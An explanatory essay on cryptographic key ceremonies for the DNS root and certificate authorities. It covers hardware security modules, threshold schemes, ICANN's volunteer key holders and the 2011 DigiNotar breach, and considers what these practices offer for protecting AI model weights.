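# Key ceremonies for the DNS root and certificate authorities, and what they offer for guarding AI model weights

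## Keys, hardware modules and the purpose of a ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating, using, copying or destroying an important cryptographic key. Several people take part so that none of them can use the key alone. The best-known ceremonies are for the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the DNS, has held a ceremony about four times a year since 2010 for the key at the top of the system. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' public keys by signing them, also hold ceremonies and began doing so earlier.

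AI developers have a related problem in guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. A developer can encrypt them, but must then guard the decryption keys. Whether the practices used for the DNS root and by certificate authorities would help depends on the kind of key and how people use it.

### Signing and encrypting

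A digital signature depends on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key could be the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. Here 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16 to get 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the original message. If someone changes the message to 5, the check still gives 4, which doesn't match the altered message. The private key is easy to work out with numbers this small, so real keys run to hundreds of digits. Real signers also first reduce the message to a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message does.

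Encryption uses a key to hide a message. For example, adding the secret key 7413 to the PIN 2059 digit by digit, and dropping the tens, gives 9462. A stranger who sees only that result learns nothing about the PIN, but someone with the key can subtract it to get 2059 back. The same key encrypts and decrypts here, as it usually does for large files, though those use far stronger arithmetic. A stolen decryption key lets the thief read the encrypted data, rather than forge signatures as a stolen signing key would.

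### Chains of trust

A public key is of little use until people know whose it is. When a browser connects to example.org, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to example.org. A certificate authority signs this certificate with its working key. A second certificate, signed with the authority's root key, confirms that the working key belongs to the authority. There is no higher key to confirm the root key, so the browser accepts it because it is on a list that came with the software.

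The DNS now has a similar chain, but its original 1980s design had no signatures. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, could check only that an answer seemed to come from the right address, and ICANN's *DNSSEC* explains that an attacker can easily fake that. Someone who put a false answer into a resolver's memory could send a bank's customers to a copy of the bank's website. Under the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), the owner of each zone, a separately run part of the directory, signs the zone's data so that a resolver can detect false answers.

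Parents vouch for children. According to DNSimple's *The DNSSEC Chain of Trust*, documentation from a company that hosts domains, the operator of example.com computes a digest of its own top key, and .com publishes that digest and signs it. At the root there are two keys. The key signing key (KSK), in the custody of ICANN's affiliate PTI, signs only the root's set of keys. The zone signing key (ZSK), in the custody of the company Verisign, signs the contents of the root from day to day. Most zones below the root have a similar pair, so IPAM Worldwide's *Why you probably need two DNSSEC keys per zone* (2018) counts two key checks per zone. For example.org they go as follows:

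1. The resolver starts from the trust anchor, the public half of the KSK, which is already in its software. With it the resolver checks the signature on the root's set of keys and so comes to trust the ZSK.
2. With the ZSK, it checks the root's signature on the digest of .org's top key.
3. It fetches .org's keys, confirms that the top one matches the digest, and uses that key to check .org's working key.
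4. It uses .org's working key to check the digest of example.org's top key, and repeats the two checks one level down.
5. It checks the signature on the address of example.org.

Why have two keys per zone at all? Resolvers make no distinction between them, as Kolkman et al. (2012), in *DNSSEC Operational Practices, Version 2*, point out in their guidance for operators. The reason is convenience. An operator can keep the top key on a smartcard in a safe and the working key on a server where staff can reach it. If the working key leaks, the top key signs a replacement. (Kolkman et al. add that the split gains little where hardware already protects both keys well.)

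Replacing the KSK itself is much harder, because resolvers everywhere need the new trust anchor first, and nobody can reach all their operators. The current key, KSK-2024, began signing on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the official register of root keys, lists only two earlier keys that signed the root.

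The root zone has no parent zone to authenticate its key. *Root Signing Ceremony*, an explainer from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, presents the public ceremony as the substitute. That is roughly right, but a resolver can't check a ceremony as it can a signature. The ceremony gives people reason to believe that the KSK is what ICANN claims it is, and software makers act on that belief when they ship the trust anchor.

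### What a hardware module can and cannot do

Both kinds of root key are normally kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that safeguards keys and computes with them internally, so they never leave it unencrypted. The glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes both functions in its definition. A computer sends the HSM a digest and receives a signature, but never receives the private key.

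The protection is partly crude and physical. Thales' *Tamper Protection*, a page from the manufacturer's manual, describes an aluminium shell filled with hardened epoxy, so that anyone who tries to reach the circuit board leaves marks and probably destroys it. Some modules also erase their keys when they detect tampering. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers who attend the ceremonies, the modules for the DNS root can do this, and ICANN never connects them to a network.

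However, an HSM cannot distinguish proper requests from improper ones, and it works for anyone who can activate it. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that kept its HSM in a physically well-secured room. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for the Dutch government, found that the intruder had come in over the network and taken over all eight certificate servers. Issuing a certificate also required the matching private key to be active in the HSM. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but log entries showed some servers signing routine lists automatically, so at least some keys had been left active. The intruder could use an active key without removing it from the HSM, so the epoxy offered no protection. The report identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that there might be more.

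Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, a security practitioner's essay, describes the general problem. The password or access token for the HSM is often stored in a file on the server that uses it, and anyone who copies the file can use the key. The essay considers HSMs well suited to root keys, which seldom change and must outlast the staff who look after them. A carelessly configured module can also allow theft. The standard programming interface lets one key encrypt another for export, and on such a module an intruder who chooses the encrypting key can steal the other.

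The owner must still keep the module and its credentials apart until policy allows them to be brought together. In a 2014 discussion on an ICANN mailing list, one participant remarked that unauthorised access to the root's HSM would be bad. A reply signed Mike (2014) called this a misperception, arguing that a good HSM without its credentials is a lump of iron and could in principle be kept under a bed. Thales also makes its customers responsible for keeping the two apart, but it concedes that a well-equipped laboratory might get through the casing, so the module itself may need physical protection too.

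A threshold is the usual way to keep a module and its credentials apart. Under an M-of-N rule, at least M of the N holders must act together. If an HSM starts only when three of seven people present their smartcards, two dishonest holders can do nothing, and the owner can lose four cards and still start the module. A threshold of seven would make collusion very difficult, but one lost card would lock everyone out. If the threshold were one, a thief would need only one card. ICANN chose three of seven for activating the modules that hold the KSK. Some systems enforce the rule inside the HSM, while others split a secret mathematically or put the credentials in boxes with different locks. None of these methods helps if M holders collude, or if M honest holders approve something they don't understand.

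### One encrypted checkpoint

For an AI developer, the secret is a file, such as a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. A checkpoint with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. HSMs are slow and often become a bottleneck, according to Unmitigated Risk's essay, so the developer uses two keys rather than passing the whole file through an HSM.

Software on a server generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with a wrapping key that stays inside. The server stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the plain copy. To load the model later, a server sends the wrapped data key to the HSM, receives the plain data key back and decrypts the weights into memory. The HSM handles only the data key, so if the developer later changes the wrapping key, only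 those 32 bytes need to be encrypted again.

The wrapping key never leaves the HSM in readable form, but the data key does every time the checkpoint is loaded. Anyone who copies the data key from the server's memory can then decrypt that checkpoint anywhere, at any time, without the HSM. Some key services therefore require remote attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware about the software it is running, before they release any key. Both keys count as weight-decryption keys, since anyone with the stored files and either key can read the weights. After loading, the weights themselves are also in memory. Kolkman et al. remark of the DNS that there is little point in obsessively protecting a key while neglecting the zone files it signs. This matters more for AI models, because the weights are the secret being protected, while zone files are mostly public.

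### Misuse in public and misuse in private

A root signing key can lie unused for most of its life. In one session the KSK signs the root's key sets for the next few months, and then the HSM goes back into its safe. A certificate authority's root key needs to work only when there is a new working key to sign, or some similar rare task. Decryption keys for a model in service have no such rest. Every server that starts up, or switches from one model to another, has to obtain the data key before it can answer a single user. Calling people to a vault each time would be absurd. (The key to an archived checkpoint that nobody is running can sleep as soundly as any root key, so the difference lies in how a developer uses the weights as much as in the mathematics.)

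Misuse of a signing key can also be visible to outsiders, because a forged signature is useless until the forger shows it to someone. At DigiNotar, an intruder obtained a certificate for google.com, which an attacker then used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. Each deceived browser had to receive the certificate, so there was evidence on machines the attacker did not control, and the certificate's content became public on 28 August 2011. By then the attack had been going on for weeks, and a forger with only a few targets might have escaped notice altogether.

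A thief can decrypt stolen weights on private hardware unobserved, but using the developer's HSM may leave a log of requests. Gamache (2011), in *why we use hardware security modules*, saw some value in this because an attacker who has to send each item to the module for decryption is slower and easier to catch than one who has copied the key. With a wrapped data key, however, the attacker needs only one request, which looks like a request from any server loading the model. Unmitigated Risk's essay also criticises the logs for recording too little about which program made each request.

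A copy of the weights also can't be revoked the way a root key can. When browser makers removed DigiNotar's root keys from their lists of trusted roots, the forged certificates stopped working in updated browsers.

### What a ceremony is for

"Ceremony" ordinarily means the event in the vault, but the security researcher Carl Ellison gave the word a wider sense in a 2007 paper. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) reproduces the abstract. A network protocol specifies what computers send to each other. Ellison's ceremony is a protocol that also includes people as nodes, so what they read on a screen, tell each other or pass across a table counts as communication. Protocol designers tend to write that an administrator will obtain some key "out of band", by means outside the specification, without analysing how. Ellison argued that "what is out-of-band to a protocol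 is in-band to a ceremony", so designers can analyse it with much the same tools. By this definition logging in to a bank is a ceremony, and key ceremonies are a small and unusually formal subset.

A ceremony that relies on people has to allow for what they do badly. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023), a study of how to look after cryptocurrency keys, says that people can recognise somebody they know, which machines cannot, but that they also have poor memory, limited attention and unpredictable behaviour. Its design rules, taken from Carlos and Price, include never giving people an unfeasible task and never relying on them to authenticate strangers or digital objects. Asking a witness to glance at two 64-character digests and declare them identical comes close to breaking both rules. Later work has tried to make this analysis formal, including *Nothing is Out-of-Band* (Fila and Radomirovic,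 2024). *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) defines a human error as an unwanted departure from the prescribed actions with no particular goal behind it, which distinguishes a clumsy participant from a malicious one.

In a key ceremony, the threshold and the witnesses guard against a single dishonest insider. An administrator who wanted a private copy of the key would have to make it in front of people whose job is to watch, with equipment that needs their cooperation to start. The script guards against error by fixing each step in advance, so that a second person can notice when the first skips one. A root key that nobody can use any more is nearly as much trouble as a stolen one, so organisers also make backup copies during the ceremony, under the same scrutiny, and appoint more holders than the threshold requires.

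Doubt can also arise, possibly years later, about what was done. DigiNotar shows how damaging such doubt can be. The company had no records of when staff had used the smartcards, and it kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled and had tampered with. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore could not treat a lack of suspicious log entries as evidence that there had been no misuse. Since nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, the rules required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities, including the genuine ones.

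A ceremony produces evidence as it happens and gives it to people outside the organisation. *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, says the root's ceremonies exist for this reason, because asking the internet to trust the KSK blindly would not work. APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021) suggests judging a ceremony by whether it has witnesses and a recording, and whether the organisers document any departure from the usual procedure. A ceremony could meet these criteria and still fail to protect the key if staff leave it active after the witnesses leave.

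## 1995 to 2011: certificate authorities take their root keys offline

Website owners want certificates quickly, so a certificate authority needs a signing key in use on a machine that can receive applications. If that key were the root key, anyone who broke into the machine could issue certificates for any website in the authority's name. Authorities avoid this by dividing the work between two levels of key.

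### What an offline root buys

The industry calls the working keys intermediate keys. They sign websites' certificates on connected servers, while the root key stays in storage. *Offline Certification Authority Best Practices*, a guide from Entrust, which sells HSMs, describes the usual arrangement. The root's computer is not connected to any network, so nobody can attack it over one, and an HSM also protects the key.

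Suppose an authority has three intermediate keys, each of which has signed 100,000 certificates, and an intruder gains control of one. Staff take the root key out of storage and use it to revoke the bad intermediate and to certify a replacement. A hundred thousand websites need new certificates, but the other 200,000 are unaffected, and the root stays on the browsers' lists. If the intruder had controlled the root, all 300,000 would need replacing. The authority would also have to persuade every browser maker to drop the old root and accept a new one. (The cheaper repair works only if browsers learn of the revocation. A browser that never checks will accept the bad intermediate until it expires.)

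An offline root must still periodically sign a revocation list, which names certificates that are no longer valid, and someone has to carry the list to a public server. Entrust warns that if the list is unavailable, people who rely on the certificates may be unable to use them. A root also typically lasts 20 years, during which its computer, HSM and operating system all become obsolete several times. Staff who never met the original installers must be able to move the key to new equipment, so the installation records are as important as the hardware.

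As Entrust concedes, the design of certificates doesn't require the root key to be offline. The chain of signatures looks the same either way, so a browser can't tell whether a root key is in a safe or attached to the office network. Users depend on what the authority tells them and on whoever checks it.

### VeriSign's nine shares

VeriSign, founded in 1995 and now the holder of the DNS root's ZSK, was an early seller of certificates. In its practice statement, VeriSign (1997) described three top keys, one for each class of certificate it sold, with issuing keys beneath them. It credited design principles such as the hierarchy to the specification for SET, a card-payment protocol from Mastercard and Visa. The company also planned a single root above the three top keys but had not yet created it, partly because some customers' software could not handle the planned 2,048-bit key.

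VeriSign kept each top key in tamper-resistant hardware and divided control of it into nine shares, any five of which were enough to sign with the key. It also had four shares for disaster recovery, which required any three of them. If these shares unlocked a full copy of the key, as their purpose suggests, three colluding holders could have signed with it, even though normal signing required five.

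The rules for holders already included many of the steps in a modern key ceremony. Nobody could accept a share unless a majority of the holders had watched it being created and distributed and had followed its custody since. Each holder received the share on a physical device, inspected it and signed a form. Holders were not allowed to reveal their role or name other holders. In a disaster, they had to check a challenge phrase, so that nobody could sabotage the recovery by luring them to the wrong place, and then bring their shares to the recovery site in person. For the planned root, VeriSign intended to give some shares to people who were not its employees.

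Issuing keys had lower thresholds because they were used daily. Two of six shares, plus a "common key", enabled an issuing key to sign customers' certificates. The common key kept certain modules running, so the people holding shares did not have to leave them inside. This made the shares safer, but also meant that an issuing key could remain in use after the holders had left.

The statement's sections on the hierarchy and the shares do not require anyone to disconnect the top keys' hardware from a network. A key that needs five people to activate it will be idle most of the time, but somebody still has to deactivate it after use. Outsiders also had little means of checking whether VeriSign followed the statement, because the company treated its audit trail, audit reports and detailed security measures as confidential.

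Even so, the text spread widely. VeriSign offered to license it to other businesses, and the practice statement of CrossCert (2003), a South Korean authority, carries a VeriSign copyright notice. ICANN's statement for the DNS root, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010), carries one too and is based on VeriSign's text of 1996 to 2004.

### Accountants as auditors

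VeriSign required a yearly audit by an accountant with expertise in computer security or an accredited security professional. But the industry had no common standard for audits and no report that customers could see. The American and Canadian institutes of accountants supplied a standard with the WebTrust programme for certificate authorities. AICPA (2000), the American institute, dates version 1.0 to 25 August 2000, while CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) gives July.

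The programme had a commercial purpose. According to CPA Canada's *Overview of WebTrust services*, the institutes wanted to make consumers more confident about buying things online and about the certificates that protected those purchases. An accounting firm examines an authority against the published criteria and reports its findings. Later rules on witnessing key creation grew out of this programme. PKI Forum (2001), an industry consortium, endorsed both WebTrust and a related American standard for certificate practices and policies a year after WebTrust's launch. By August 2007, VeriSign was listing its WebTrust audit report beside its root certificates in its public repository, a considerable change from the secrecy of 1997.

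Version 2.0 of the criteria came out in March 2011. That month an intruder obtained false certificates from Comodo, another certificate authority, and left behind a phrase in Persian. The same phrase appeared in July in a script at DigiNotar.

### The route into DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for legally binding signatures and for Dutch government services, including vehicle and property registration. Its certificate servers and their HSM were in a room behind a series of electronic doors, and entry required a PIN and a hand scan. Approving a customer's request required two people.

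These precautions covered only the building and the paperwork. An approval was an entry in a database, and the certificate software automatically signed any request that reached it. The certificate servers shared a networked HSM. Administrators could operate all the systems by remote desktop, so an intruder with their rights could do the same without passing the hand scanner.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues, who investigated for the Dutch security company Fox-IT, reconstructed the route:

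1. On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two public web servers that were running outdated software with known security holes, and installed scripts for moving files in and out.
2. The intruder then reached a database server in the office network, apparently with a password stored in a file on one of the web servers. The firewall had 156 rules, including many exceptions, and did not block the connection.
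3. By 29 June the intruder was tunnelling remote-desktop sessions through a port normally used for encrypted web traffic.
4. On 1 July the intruder entered the segment that held the certificate servers. The investigators could not say exactly how, because they did not examine the workstation where the first suspicious traffic appeared. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, and by that night the intruder had administrator rights over it.

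It took another eight days of experiments to produce a certificate. The first, for Google's sites, was issued on 10 July at 13:05. By midnight there were 283. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, for a known total of 531.

*Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, a notice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, refers to false certificates for hundreds of websites. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found only 53 names, because the intruder made many certificates for the same ones. Of these names, 46 were web domains, including those of Facebook, Skype, the Tor Project, the CIA and Mossad, and the other seven imitated certificate authorities. None of the 333 certificates the investigators recovered could properly be used to issue others.

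### Forty days between discovery and disclosure

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test was not working when the intruder began issuing certificates. Staff restored it on 19 July, and it immediately showed certificates that nobody had ordered. The company revoked those it could find and brought in a security firm, but did not make the breach public. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the breach.

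It had missed the most important certificate, which was for Google. The software's logs recorded the names on certificates but not their serial numbers, which are needed to revoke a certificate. The serial number of this one survived only in a database file that someone had deleted from the server.

Large-scale use of the certificate began on 4 August. A browser can check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's status server, following the standard practice of the time, returned "good" for serial numbers it had no record of. By 29 August it had returned "good" 654,313 times for this certificate, to 298,140 internet addresses. The figure of roughly 300,000 users comes from this count of addresses, but the true number is uncertain because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not check certificate status. Most of the requests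 from outside Iran seem to have come from relay services that hide a user's location.

The attacker also had to steer people to the wrong server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did this by planting false answers in DNS resolvers, the kind of forgery DNSSEC was designed to expose. The victims then saw what looked like a genuine Google site, where the attacker could capture passwords and read email.

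Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites and rejected this one. A Gmail user in Iran posted the warning on a Google help forum on 28 August. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. Most of the other names on the intruder's list had no such check. The status server had also received a few hundred requests about other unexplained serial numbers, which could have been tests or smaller attacks.

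On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and a director acting for the state took over operations. Most browser makers that had not already rejected DigiNotar's certificates did so then. Fox-IT delivered its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), on 5 September, the same day DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The Dutch tax administration could not do without its DigiNotar certificates immediately, so it took extra precautions and kept using them beyond 1 November, when the company's successors revoked most of the rest.

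### Which keys were active

DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used their smartcards, and the HSM erased its logs whenever someone switched it off. The automatic signing of revocation lists was the best remaining evidence of which keys were active.

| Server | Used for | Authorities signing lists automatically | Known false certificates | Unexplained serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Websites and other public services | 10 | 446 | 203 |
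| Relation | Large clients | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| Root | DigiNotar's root keys and a ministry's certificates | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Qualified | Legal signatures, government services | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Nova | Dutch Bar Association | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi | Registration of taxi drivers | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| CCV | Card payments in shops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Testing | 27 | 0 | 0 |

DigiNotar's root keys were among the active ones. The company had the two levels of key and a separate server for the root, but the root was not offline. The automatic lists suggest that the root was left active so that it could issue them periodically without anyone having to fetch a card. The intruder explored the root server on the night of 1 July and crashed a program there. No known false certificate has a root key as its issuer, but the seven unexplained serial numbers could be the remains of false certificates, or of software errors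 and abandoned requests.

An offline root would not have protected the Gmail users, because the false Google certificate was signed with an intermediate key, and intermediate keys have to be available for daily work. But keeping the root active made it harder to repair the damage, since nobody could use the root to replace the intermediates when the root itself was under suspicion. By contrast, DigiNotar issued its government certificates with intermediate keys under a root that belonged to the Dutch state, so the state could cut off DigiNotar's intermediates and keep its own root.

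The payment keys on the CCV server come closest to a test of what worked. The intruder had taken over that server as thoroughly as the others and installed a password-cracking tool on it. The payment keys had the same kind of hardware as the website keys, behind the same doors. The known difference is that the smartcard for the payment keys was in a vault throughout, according to DigiNotar. The server's logs show no activity in the period, and these were the only keys that Hoogstraaten and colleagues felt able to clear. This evidence rests on the company's word and on logs the intruder could have altered.

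The HSM may have limited the damage. The intruder could have used a copied key to keep signing certificates elsewhere after losing access, but the last known false certificate dates from 20 July, when the intruder still had access. The damage done by then was still enough to put the company out of business.

Outside supervision did not prevent the breach either. DigiNotar was registered with the Dutch telecommunications regulator to issue legally binding signatures, and browser makers had accepted its root. Fox-IT's task was to trace the intrusion, so its findings can't establish what earlier auditors saw or missed. A yearly audit can confirm that a company owns an HSM and has rules for its smartcards, but it can't ensure that staff take the cards out during the rest of the year.

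Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommended physically separating vital systems from the internet as far as possible. This works well for a root key, but an issuing key has to receive requests. For systems that must stay connected, much of their advice was about detecting misuse early, for instance by sending logs through a one-way link to a separate server and watching for status requests about certificates that the authority has no record of issuing.

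## 2010: ICANN divides control of the DNS root key

ICANN and VeriSign began signing the DNS root in July 2010, a year before the break-in at DigiNotar. Each organisation took one key, and ICANN divided control of its own, the key-signing key (KSK), among a few dozen people, more than half of them from outside ICANN. Because the DNS has a single root, every resolver that checks signatures depends on the KSK, even if its operator distrusts ICANN. Browsers, by contrast, accept many certificate authorities, and a browser's maker can drop one that fails.

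### One key each

The US government still supervised the root in 2010. In the first edition of the practice statement, Ljunggren and colleagues describe ICANN as acting on behalf of the Department of Commerce. ICANN received and checked requests for changes, such as a new server for .org, and the department authorised them. VeriSign then edited the root zone, signed it with the ZSK and sent it to the organisations that run the root's servers.

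The department's role ended on 1 October 2016, when ICANN's new affiliate PTI took over the KSK. PTI is formally separate from ICANN, but it works under an ICANN contract and uses ICANN's premises and staff. The eighth edition of the statement, dated 14 April 2025, descends from the text that Ljunggren and colleagues drafted and otherwise keeps the 2010 division between ICANN's side and Verisign.

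The KSK is more powerful than the ZSK. Verisign could sign false contents with the ZSK, but only while PTI's signatures on that ZSK remain valid. Someone who controlled the KSK could certify a new ZSK and sign an entire false root with it. To deceive anyone, they would also need to get the false root to resolvers, and Verisign distributes the real one. They might still plant false answers in particular resolvers, as the attacker who used DigiNotar's Google certificate probably did.

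PTI bars anyone who helps to control one of the keys from helping to control the other, and the outsiders guard only the KSK. A public accounting firm audits PTI's work every year, and the firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor. Verisign uses the ZSK every day, according to *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025), and has a separate practice statement for it (Verisign, 2024).

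### Recruiting the outsiders

ICANN (2010) announced on 12 April that it would look for 21 "Trusted Community Representatives", volunteers who would help to create, back up and use the KSK. Richard Lamb, one of the authors of the practice statement, had set out the proposal that month. Brent (2010), in *Trusted Community Representatives*, a letter from ICANN's chief operating officer, explained that the scheme was provisional until ICANN had set up the first HSMs and generated the first key. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, VeriSign or the Department of Commerce. (IANA is the name for the technical registry functions that PTI now performs.)

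In *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, posted to a network operators' mailing list in July 2010, Kletnieks (2010) argued that outsiders needed to hold enough shares to stop ICANN signing anything without them. In one example, ICANN held six of twelve shares, six outsiders held one each, and the threshold was eleven. ICANN would need at least five of the outsiders, and the outsiders could do nothing without ICANN. Kletnieks considered this "about the only way to make it palatable for all concerned".

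ICANN's design follows the same principle with different numbers. Fourteen of the volunteers are Crypto Officers, seven for each of the two sites in the United States where PTI keeps the KSK. The other seven are Recovery Key Share Holders, who serve both sites. ICANN selected 35 people in 2010, including reserves. The first officers included Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Olaf Kolkman, the lead author of the guidance for DNSSEC operators.

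Anyone may apply by sending a statement of interest. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for integrity, sound judgment, an understanding of the DNS, good English and a willingness to serve unpaid. Strong technical knowledge is not the main criterion. When a place opens, staff compare the statements on file and try to make the group as a whole diverse in geography, culture and skills. They do not publish their discussions. The volunteers are outsiders, but ICANN chooses them and may pay for their travel, since they can ask for airfare, accommodation and a stipend.

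By November 2026 the fourteen officers came from thirteen countries, according to IANA's official list, *Trusted Community Representatives*. No two officers at the same site came from the same country. There were also twelve reserves.

Volunteers and staff in trusted roles go through the same screening. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), a contractor checks their criminal records, references and finances, and repeats the checks at least every five years. Grounds for rejection include a conviction for fraud in the past five years or a conviction at any time for a crime involving computers or violence. A bankruptcy or a pattern of late payments can also count against a candidate, presumably because people in debt are easier to bribe. Where a country's laws restrict these checks, ICANN may ask for more professional references. Each volunteer also signs a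 declaration that they have not been convicted of or investigated for fraud, theft or similar dishonesty in the past fifteen years.

These checks can find people who have been caught in past wrongdoing, but they are much less useful against someone with a clean record whom a government approaches after the appointment.

Officers normally attend one or two ceremonies a year, and PTI may dismiss an officer who can't attend at least one. PTI can require an officer to retire after five years, but it retires at most one per regular ceremony so that experienced officers can pass on what they know. With four ceremonies a year, replacing all fourteen officers this way would take three and a half years. Share holders have no term limit. Of the original volunteers, one officer and three share holders were still serving in November 2026.

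When an officer leaves, the old and new officers normally meet at the site and check the contents of the deposit box together. The new officer then receives two keys to a new lock, or to another box, and tries both. The volunteers have no contractual obligation to perform their duties, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), so PTI can't force them to come. This helps keep them independent, but it also means that every ceremony depends on the goodwill of at least three of them.

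### Seven people at three barriers

PTI divides the protection at each site into seven tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 lie between the outside world and the ceremony room, which is tier 4. Tier 5 is the safe room, a cage that people can enter only from the ceremony room. Tier 6 is two safes, and tier 7 is the HSMs and deposit boxes inside them.

From the safe room inwards, nobody can reach and activate an HSM without passing three barriers:

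1. A Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness must enter the safe room together. The same rule applies while they are inside, so neither may stay there alone. Neither of them knows the combination to a safe.
2. One Safe Security Controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs, and another opens the credentials safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes. Each safe has two controllers, so that one can be absent. A controller can't serve both safes or both sites, and always needs an escort.
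3. Three of the site's seven Crypto Officers open their deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, the officer's own and a guard key that the administrator holds. Inside, in a sealed and numbered bag, are the credentials that the HSM requires. The officers insert them into the HSM one at a time.

That makes seven people in four roles: one administrator, one witness, two controllers and three officers. An actual signing needs nine, according to IANA's staffing table, because it adds a second witness and a System Administrator, who looks after the equipment and door controls. A separate rule bars anyone from being alone in the ceremony room, and the two additional people can satisfy it while the others are in the cage.

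The officers are there to watch as well as to unlock. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they should comment during the ceremony and afterwards tell the wider community whether PTI conducted it properly.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a public document, sets the PIN for every officer's smartcard to 11223344. An officer could forget a private PIN between ceremonies, and that would be as bad as losing the card. But with a public PIN, anyone who gets hold of three officers' smartcards can use them, so the boxes that hold the cards matter a great deal.

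The same policy requires at least three officers to stay present while an HSM is active. DigiNotar either had no such rule or did not follow it, and its keys remained in use for signing after the people with the smartcards had left.

PTI separates control of the doors in the same way. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) allows only a System Administrator to program the access system. The controls are in the safe room, which a System Administrator can enter only with a Ceremony Administrator and a witness, neither of whom may hold the programming codes. Afterwards, the manager responsible for access compares a printed list of users with the approved one.

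IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires staff to announce every visit in advance. The monitoring company must treat an unannounced entry as an intrusion, and must do the same if it loses contact with the alarm system, since a burglar might have cut the line. The doors stay locked in a power failure. They have ordinary keyholes for emergencies, but using one always sets off an alarm.

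IANA's procedure requires at least 35 people for the two sites, counting those who never handle the KSK in routine work. Of these 35, 21 are volunteers and 14 are staff. Nobody may hold two trusted roles.

### Recovering the key

If one HSM breaks, PTI can use another, and each site has spares. PTI also needs a backup in case it loses every working module, but a thief who stole an ordinary copy of the KSK could bypass all the barriers.

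For the older HSMs, a discontinued model called the Keyper, different people hold the backup and the key that decrypts it. The HSM encrypts the KSK with another key, the storage master key, and writes the result to smartcards. Each site keeps two of these cards in its equipment safe. PTI has divided the storage master key into seven shares, one for each share holder, and any five are enough to rebuild it. The holders keep their shares in sealed bags in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and once a year they must prove that they still have them.

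The usual way to divide a key like this is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random step, say 3, and adds it to the secret once for the first share, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives 8, 11 and 14. The first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 6, so their holders can work out that one step is 3 and the secret is 8 minus 3. The holder of a single share learns nothing, because the step could have been any number. In real schemes the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so that even the size of a share reveals nothing. The shares in this example lie on a straight line; to require five shares instead of two, the owner uses a curve with four random numbers instead of one.

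Five share holders who met outside the facility could therefore rebuild the storage master key, but they would have nothing to decrypt with it. Someone who stole the smartcards from the safe would have only an encrypted copy of the KSK, which they couldn't read without the storage master key. Removing the smartcards under the official procedure requires an administrator, a witness and a controller of the equipment safe, but no Crypto Officer.

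Share holders are rarely needed. If a surviving HSM already contains the storage master key, staff can load the smartcard into that HSM without them. This may be why their threshold is five when the officers' is three. A high threshold would often cause trouble for officers, who have to assemble several times a year, but share holders might never have to assemble.

With so high a threshold, losing three shares makes the other four useless. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.4%. As long as an HSM survives, PTI can create a new storage master key and new shares, but all seven holders then have to attend. Dan Kaminsky, the researcher who found a serious flaw in the DNS in 2008, held one of the shares until his death in 2021. That September, IANA added instructions for when a holder is unavailable. Staff should try to recover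 the share and treat it as compromised if they can't show that nobody tampered with it.

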